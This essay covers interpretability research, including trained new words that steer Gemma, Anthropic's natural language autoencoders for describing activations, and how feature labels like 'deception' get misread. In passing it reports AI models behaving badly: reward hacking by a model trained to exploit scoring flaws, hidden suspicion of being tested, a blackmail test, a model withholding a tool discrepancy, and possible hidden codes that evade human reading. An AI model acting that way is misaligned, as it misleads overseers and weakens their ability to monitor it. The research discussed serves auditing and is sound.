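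A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" covers too much to be informative. Successful coinages such as "doomscroll" fall in between. Words also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", and Hewitt and colleagues hope words for machine concepts would combine with ordinary language in the same way.

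Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen as models improve, not close by itself as some people expect, because superhuman systems will know how to do things that people do not. They also think adversarial examples are likely to persist. The first claim assumes that superhuman skill depends on unfamiliar concepts, but a program can also beat people by applying familiar ones faster and more consistently.

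Others would rather map every feature and circuit, or explain a network exactly, with no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete map is feasible for large models. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to understand the worm. It is also unclear how detailed an exact explanation should be, since one could continue from layers and units down to the atoms in the chip.

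A stronger objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can combine them to express something new. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but they complain that the descriptions would be cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Their disagreement with supporters of free text is therefore mostly about convenience rather than what language can express.

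### Training a new word

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model stores a list of numbers, the token's embedding, which it looks up whenever the token appears. Hewitt and colleagues add a token that occurs in no existing text and train only its embedding:

1. Take ordinary questions and add a request that contains the new word $w$, such as "Give me a $w$ answer".
2. Pair each question with an answer that has the intended property and one that lacks it.
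3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favors the first kind of answer.

In symbols:

$$\min_{e_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Here $e_w$ is the new embedding, $x$ is the question with its added request, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model is more likely to produce $y_c$ than $y_r$. Training changes only $e_w$, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

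One of the first new words stood for diversity. When Google's model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favored 5 and 7. It had only about a 20 percent chance of hitting the right number in 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69 percent chance in ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven properties in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). They used 700 questions to train each word and 100 others to test it. Then they asked the model what the words meant, and checked each answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect.

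The table shows how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training answers each version reproduced. For the long description, the model answered twelve open questions about the word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into one instruction.

| Property | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Shorter answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
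| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, although the model had never seen a description of any of the words during training. For example, it said the word for wrong answers meant "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The exception was the word that made the model say "like" more often. Even its 32 percent may be too high, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often the replies used "like" and copied the habit without any description of it.

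### "Give me a lack answer"

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word that produces one-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they look odd or unrelated to people but affect models much as the new word does.

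If such synonyms are common, they are a problem for automated labelling. A labeller could label a brevity feature "lack", and a judge built on a similar model might predict the feature's activations well from that label. The label would get a high detection score, but a human reader couldn't tell from it what the feature does.

"Machine-only" is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The researchers did not ask any people for a "lack answer", and many people might well write something short, since the word suggests something is missing. They also compared "lack" with questions that had no added request, so part of the effect may come from asking for any unusual kind of answer. On the scale used in the table, "lack" closed about 65 percent of the gap. "Text", another synonym the model offered for the same word, closed 60 percent, while "record" closed none.

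Some synonyms also seem to reflect where training started. The researchers initialized the new embeddings by copying the embedding of "accurate" for the three words about length and that of "single" for the other four. The model's synonyms for the word for shorter answers included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Its synonyms for the word that promotes "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 percent of the gap. A new word can keep some of the meaning of the old word it was copied from, at least in the synonyms the model gives for it. Training the same word from several starting points would show how much those synonyms depend on the starting point.

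### Can people learn what the words mean?

Both papers test whether models respond to new words, not whether people understand them. People cannot read an embedding, so they have to learn what an unfamiliar string means from examples or from a description in ordinary words, which bring their own associations. The position paper's evidence that people can learn machine concepts is the AlphaZero study, in which people learned the concepts without being given names for them.

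In one experiment in the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word, $\text{good}_M$, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely $\text{good}_M$" tiramisu recipe, but declined to help, citing hazardous ingredients, when asked for an "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" one. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind and 3.2 for the second. Readers can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but they could have learned the same thing from the scored answers without the new word.

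The seven properties in the October paper already had English names. Another new word came closer to a machine concept, standing for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Researchers can measure this property, but it has no everyday name. With the word in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers think Gemma learned part of the meaning from short answers, which are often also probable. A word can therefore transfer a concept from one model to another even if nobody can say exactly what the concept is, which helps people control a model but does little to help them understand it.

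Neither paper trains a word from the activating examples of an SAE feature, although the method would allow it. Such a word would still depend on the corpus and on how the SAE's dictionary is divided into features. If a feature fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, its new word would name the mixture accurately, but readers might mistake the mixture for a newly discovered concept. To test whether new words help people, researchers could show two groups the same examples of a feature, give one group a familiar label and the other a new word, and compare how well they predict where else the feature fires.

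### Describing an activation in free text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take the opposite approach and use more of the existing language. They work at Anthropic, and they published the method in May 2026. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this quantity small:

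$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstructor's output. A sparse autoencoder minimizes the same squared error, but uses a list of feature strengths instead of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

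Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\big]}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. If that error were 0.50 and the error after reading the descriptions were 0.15, the fraction would be 0.70. The systems trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

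A description of this kind doesn't rely on a fixed list of categories. The verbalizer describes everything at one token together, in up to about 500 tokens of text, then starts again at the next. It doesn't have to force a mixed activation into one short phrase, and nobody has to decide in advance how many features there are. However, these descriptions lack the stable units of a dictionary, whose features different people can look up, test and argue about. Two descriptions of similar activations may use different words, and a reader has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

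Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was about grabbing a carrot. The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and mostly chose "mouse" or "house", although the team counts only about half of the attempts as successful.

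That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, a problem another experiment avoids. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and was more effective than a random change to the activation. However, the behavior was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

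### Do the words mean what they seem to mean?

The loss does not require the text to make sense to a person. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the final systems for a hidden code by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the losses did not grow as training went on. If the reconstructor had relied on a code in the exact wording or order, the losses should have been larger. Condensing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, reduced the variance explained much more,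 but those changes delete information, so they are a poor test for hidden codes.

These tests would be less likely to catch a code based on meaning. If "lack" stood for brevity in both copies of a model, its French translation might work just as well. The descriptions already contain false details that seem to help the reconstructor find roughly the right activation, but would mislead a person who took them literally. When the researchers deleted individual claims, losing a true one hurt the reconstruction most on average, but losing a false one related to the text hurt more than losing an unrelated one.

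### False claims about the text

The descriptions often contain false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from the carrot couplet, where the description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though nothing like it appears in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another description named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage does not mention.

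Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so more of the same training may not remove them.

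Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims. This is sensible, but it removes some of their advantage over labels, because themes like "historical chronicle" and "playful verse" are the sort of familiar categories that a short label would have supplied. Anything unusual that a network represented would probably show up in the details, which readers have the most reason to doubt.

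False claims about the input are also the easiest to catch, because anyone can check the input, whereas a claim that the model was planning a rhyme or suspecting a test can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could infer things that the activation does not contain. They found strong agreement between its descriptions and SAE features, but the descriptions are often more specific, so the agreement covers mainly their broader claims.

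### What the method still imposes

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. To start its training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write summaries, then trained the verbalizer to produce the matching summary from each activation. Claude never saw the activations. The researchers prompted it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the snippet and to list the four or five most important features.

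The prompt also suggested ten types of feature, including grammatical constraints, genre, narrative momentum and the writer's degree of certainty, but described them as inspiration, not a checklist. It required the last item in each summary to describe the final token. This scheme is looser than Network Dissection's list of concepts, but someone still chose it before looking at any activations.

The prompt's influence lasts through the later training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that the summaries keep their style of short paragraphs with topic headings. The description of the carrot couplet still follows the prompt's outline, beginning with the poem's structure, moving on to its informal tone and ending with a paragraph about the final token. The researchers say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

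A penalty during reinforcement learning also helps keep the text readable. Such penalties usually discourage a model from moving far from its starting version, which here imitates Claude's summaries. The pressure toward readable text may therefore be hard to separate from the pressure toward Claude's categories. Without any such constraint, the descriptions might come closer to the network's own distinctions, but they would be unreadable.

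Training adds something beyond the imitation. The summaries alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half the final figure. Training also made the descriptions better at revealing facts that the researchers knew from the context, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent in accuracy for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. It is still unknown whether training changed the categories or only filled in the same outline more accurately.

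The check for labeler bias would work here too. Researchers could keep the activations fixed, change the starting summaries, and see which statements appear every time. The new summaries could come from another company's model, from people, or from a prompt that suggests different types of feature. The three Claude systems cannot provide this comparison because they all started from the same training data. The experiment would take a lot of computing but is feasible. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

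Free description removes one source of borrowed categories, which is the question itself. Other researchers have trained models to answer questions about an activation, such as whether an assistant refused for ethical reasons. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percent, and the models produced confident but made-up answers based on whatever the question suggested. A verbalizer describes an activation without being asked a question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence that the model is representing Russian than a "yes" to a direct question would be.

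The text also leaves between 20 and 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Part of this may be noise, and the figure is a poor measure of missing meaning, since the system for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance of the three but did best on four of five tests of content. But the model may be unable to put some of what an activation encodes into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which are inputs that set off a behavior someone has planted in a model. The model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. A machine concept could be lost in the same way, or the verbalizer could replace it with the nearest familiar one, and the text would read equally smoothly either way.

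### Relying on the text in practice

Anthropic already uses the descriptions when it audits new models, and it has since moved further toward tools of this kind. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team's long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and that program produced its large feature dictionaries.

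Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. This translation is also needed more now, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of what it does.

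Anthropic now uses text-based tools as the basis for monitors on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The method published in May also writes hundreds of tokens about every token it examines. This becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, so somebody has to choose which parts of a longer transcript to examine.

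## Do labels mean the same to those who write them and those who rely on them?

Most people who use a feature label or a free-text description have not seen what its author saw, so they may understand it differently. This need not cause trouble, because groups with different aims often work well together using things that each group understands in its own way. Sociologists call such things boundary objects.

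### One museum, several purposes

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea from the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Annie Alexander, who founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it, wanted to record California's animals before they disappeared. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence that changes in the environment drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation, trappers wanted money for skins, and the university wanted prestige.

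A single specimen could serve all of them, and nobody had to accept anyone else's reasons for wanting it. Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without consensus if they share objects that are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but stable enough for everyone to recognize. Maps worked the same way. The collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the outline of the state.

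A boundary object is therefore a success. The differences in meaning did little harm at the museum because people knew about them and planned for them. Alexander complained that trappers broke the skulls the scientists needed, and she knew that most trappers saw only the commercial value of a skin. Collectors filled in a standard form for each animal, which required no knowledge of evolutionary theory. Grinnell thought that writing specimen labels took "exceptional genius plus training", and he traced many published errors to mistakes on labels.

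Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they cover the director and the patron in much more detail than the other groups, so their history is weaker evidence of how well the arrangement suited the trappers and collectors.

### Where the term stops applying

Star later thought that other writers had stretched the term "boundary object". In a 2010 article, published in French as *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, she objected that most of them had taken up only the idea that people can interpret an object differently. She thought they had neglected the shared work that gives the object its form, and the way people move between a loose common version and a precise local one. Stoytcheva explains in *The American flag in context* that one of Star's examples was the American flag. People disagree about what it means, but Star was more interested in studying the people whose work brings them together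 around it. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* also stresses that Star saw these objects as arising when communities with different interests have to collaborate on something specific.

Only some feature labels meet this standard. Researchers who run experiments on the same features share a task. Like the outline of California, the feature's number stays fixed while each researcher fills in different details. But someone who reads in a safety report that a "deception" feature was inactive has no part in that work and can't easily question the word. A label that its readers cannot check is closer to another way of handling conflicting concerns that Star and Griesemer mention, which is to impose one group's representation on everybody.

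### One label, four readers

Suppose a researcher reads 40 snippets that activate a feature. Nearly all come from novels and news stories about people who lie, such as con artists and unfaithful spouses, so the researcher labels the feature "deception". To this researcher, the word is shorthand for the snippets, and its limits are obvious.

An auditor finds the feature by searching a directory for "deception", and takes the label to mean what they were looking for. They run some transcripts through the model and the feature never fires, but this may be only because the transcripts contain no stories about liars.

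A developer suppresses the feature to make the model more honest, assuming the label describes what the feature controls. The model then writes fewer stories about liars. The developer could easily mistake this for an improvement in honesty, although only the topics the model writes about have changed.

Finally, a safety report states that "deception features were not active during testing". A reader who has never heard of activating examples will probably take this as a statement about the model's intentions. Each person has used the word "deception" reasonably, but its meaning has shifted from a topic in the text to a motive of the model, and nobody had a reason to notice because the word stayed the same.

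Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a real example of the ambiguity, with a free-text description instead of a feature label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The description of its activation at that answer referred to deception.

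From that word alone, a reader might conclude that the model had planned to deceive the user. The researchers also had the descriptions of earlier tokens, and because none mentioned deception, they concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy. A separate analysis showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. This explains where the number came from, but not what "deception" meant in the description.

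The lack of earlier mentions doesn't settle the question either, because the descriptions can miss things. In another test, the model wrote that it might be being evaluated, yet the descriptions of neighboring tokens did not mention this. The researchers' reading is plausible, and they had much more evidence than someone who received only the word.

### Features that researchers group and name by hand

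Researchers sometimes name features to suit one particular analysis. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how they influence one another and the output. Such a graph is too crowded to read, so the researchers manually grouped features with similar roles and named the groups. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

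A name that works for one prompt may be wrong elsewhere. In a graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, researchers at Anthropic grouped a feature under "Michael Jordan" even though it fires more strongly on the word "synergy". The grouping makes sense when explaining how the model arrives at "basketball", but anyone who copied the name into a directory of features would mislead people about what activates the feature most.

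Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling their feature labels "very rough interpretations" and their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". They publish interactive versions of the diagrams that let readers inspect the features. They chose the names and groups before testing them, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed. When they replaced "Texas" with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

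Most feature labels lack such evidence. The experiments tested whole groups, so they do not confirm that a group's name fits every member. The published cases are also successes, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

An experienced person takes about two hours to analyze one prompt by hand, according to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, so several researchers have tried to automate the work of grouping features. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model sorts features into groups using their descriptions. On two-step questions about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

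This pipeline adds another user that has the labels but not the examples. The pipeline worked well on questions where the researchers already knew which step to look for, but an error in a feature's description could carry over into the name of a group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out that researchers often don't check labels by intervening on the features. It proposes grouping features by how they respond to a small set of prompts about the concept.

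### When a grader decides what counts

Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected one without mentioning it, so they turned the free-text descriptions into a measure of evaluation awareness:

1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript.
2. Generate a description of the activation at each token.
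3. Have a language model, the grader, decide whether each description refers to a test.
4. Count the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

The hardest part was getting the grader to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task that resembles one. "Consistent with swebench task format" counts because it names SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming skill, but a description that mentions an Indian chemistry exam format does not. Other people might draw this line elsewhere, since recognizing a benchmark's format is not quite the same as believing that somebody is running the benchmark.

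Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them, disagreeing on about six. This is good evidence that the grader applies the category as its designers intended. The figure is not corrected for chance, and it doesn't measure whether the model believed it was in a test, because nobody can observe that belief directly.

Since one description is enough to flag a transcript, the result also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a share $q$ of all the descriptions in a transcript would count, the probability of flagging it is about

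$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

If one in every 200 descriptions is of this kind, the probability is 22 percent. For the same model, it would be 5 percent with a sample of ten tokens and 63 percent with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and warn that a figure of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

The researchers recommend using the measure for comparisons, a use that is better supported. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share of transcripts counted as aware fell or stayed the same in every one, though some of the differences could be noise. Steering the model toward or away from suspicion also moved the share in the expected direction.

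The measure produced both false positives and false negatives. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions were probably right about the topic, but the measure counted them as suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, so the measure must have missed some cases.

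The researchers plan to include such checks in future audits. According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, Star imagined that boundary objects turn into standards over time, while new boundary objects form around whatever the standards leave out. If this measure becomes a standard, one grader's instructions will determine what "evaluation awareness" means to many people who have never read those instructions.

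### How qualifications get lost

The people who write labels often know that the labels are incomplete. Of the 70 notes in the hand-labeled collection that McCann studied, 39 qualify the label with words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". One note on a "plural nouns" feature reads "mainly in PPs, object position. not sure if spurious" (PPs are prepositional phrases, such as "on the tables"). People who use a directory that shows only the label see neither the restriction nor the doubt.

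The 39 notes don't reliably show how many labels need qualifying. Some may only add detail, since McCann also counts words like "includes". But notes were optional, and about nine in ten features have none. A blank field could mean the label fits well or the labeler was in a hurry.

A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat". Feature labels have the opposite problem, because they often appear without the features they describe. Someone who has only the label in a report can't check it against the feature, as a museum visitor could check a label against the animal.

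### Do readers trust labels too much?

There is little evidence on this question. Experiments with feature labels have mostly measured whether people can write them, approve them or use them to predict activations, rather than what a reader of a safety report concludes about a model from a label alone.

An expert in the DECODE study read "missing" before looking at the examples and wrongly rejected the labels. This shows that a label's wording can influence a careful reader, but the expert's mistake was the opposite of trusting labels too much. The expert also had the examples on the screen, unlike most people who read a label in a report.

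An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is closer to real auditing, although the auditors were AI agents. The agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favored chocolate. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these flaws.

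SAE features did not reliably help. They led agents to individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not to the idea that connected those habits. Free-text descriptions helped agents find the connection, even without access to the model's training data. An auditor can therefore have reasonable labels for several features and still miss what matters most.

This result has more to do with gaps in the dictionary than with trust. The researchers trained the SAE only on general text. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included documents about the flaws.

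Researchers could test trust directly and fairly easily by giving three groups the same safety report, with labels alone, with labels and notes, or with labels and activating examples. They could ask each group when the features would fire and what the findings imply about the model. If all three groups gave similar answers, losing the notes and examples would matter less than it seems to.

### What should travel with a label

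Several researchers publish, or have proposed publishing, information that could accompany a label. McCann wants researchers to report a label's detection score together with the number of features that share the label. Lindsey and colleagues link their diagrams to views of the underlying features. Other proposals include warnings about languages in which a feature is unreliable and records of what happens when somebody changes its strength.

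Grinnell's standard forms suggest a way to combine these proposals. A form for the hypothetical "deception" feature might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Model, layer, dictionary and feature number |
| Basis for the label | One researcher read 40 snippets of web text |
| Known limits | Fires mostly on stories about liars, rarely when the writer is the one deceiving |
| Other features with this label | 11 |
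| Effect of suppressing it | Fewer liars in stories; effect on the model's own honesty unknown |

The auditor would learn from the limits that an inactive feature is weak evidence about whether the model is deceiving anyone, and the developer would learn that nobody has tested the effect they want.

The form would have to stay short, just as Grinnell had to keep his instructions simple enough that they did not interfere with camping and catching animals. Software could fill in most of it. Filling in the known limits would take more work, because somebody has to look for texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature.

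Few readers of a safety report would open the form, so the report's author would need to state the important limits in the text. "A feature that responds mainly to stories about liars was not active" is longer than "deception features were not active", but readers are much less likely to mistake it for a finding about the model's honesty.
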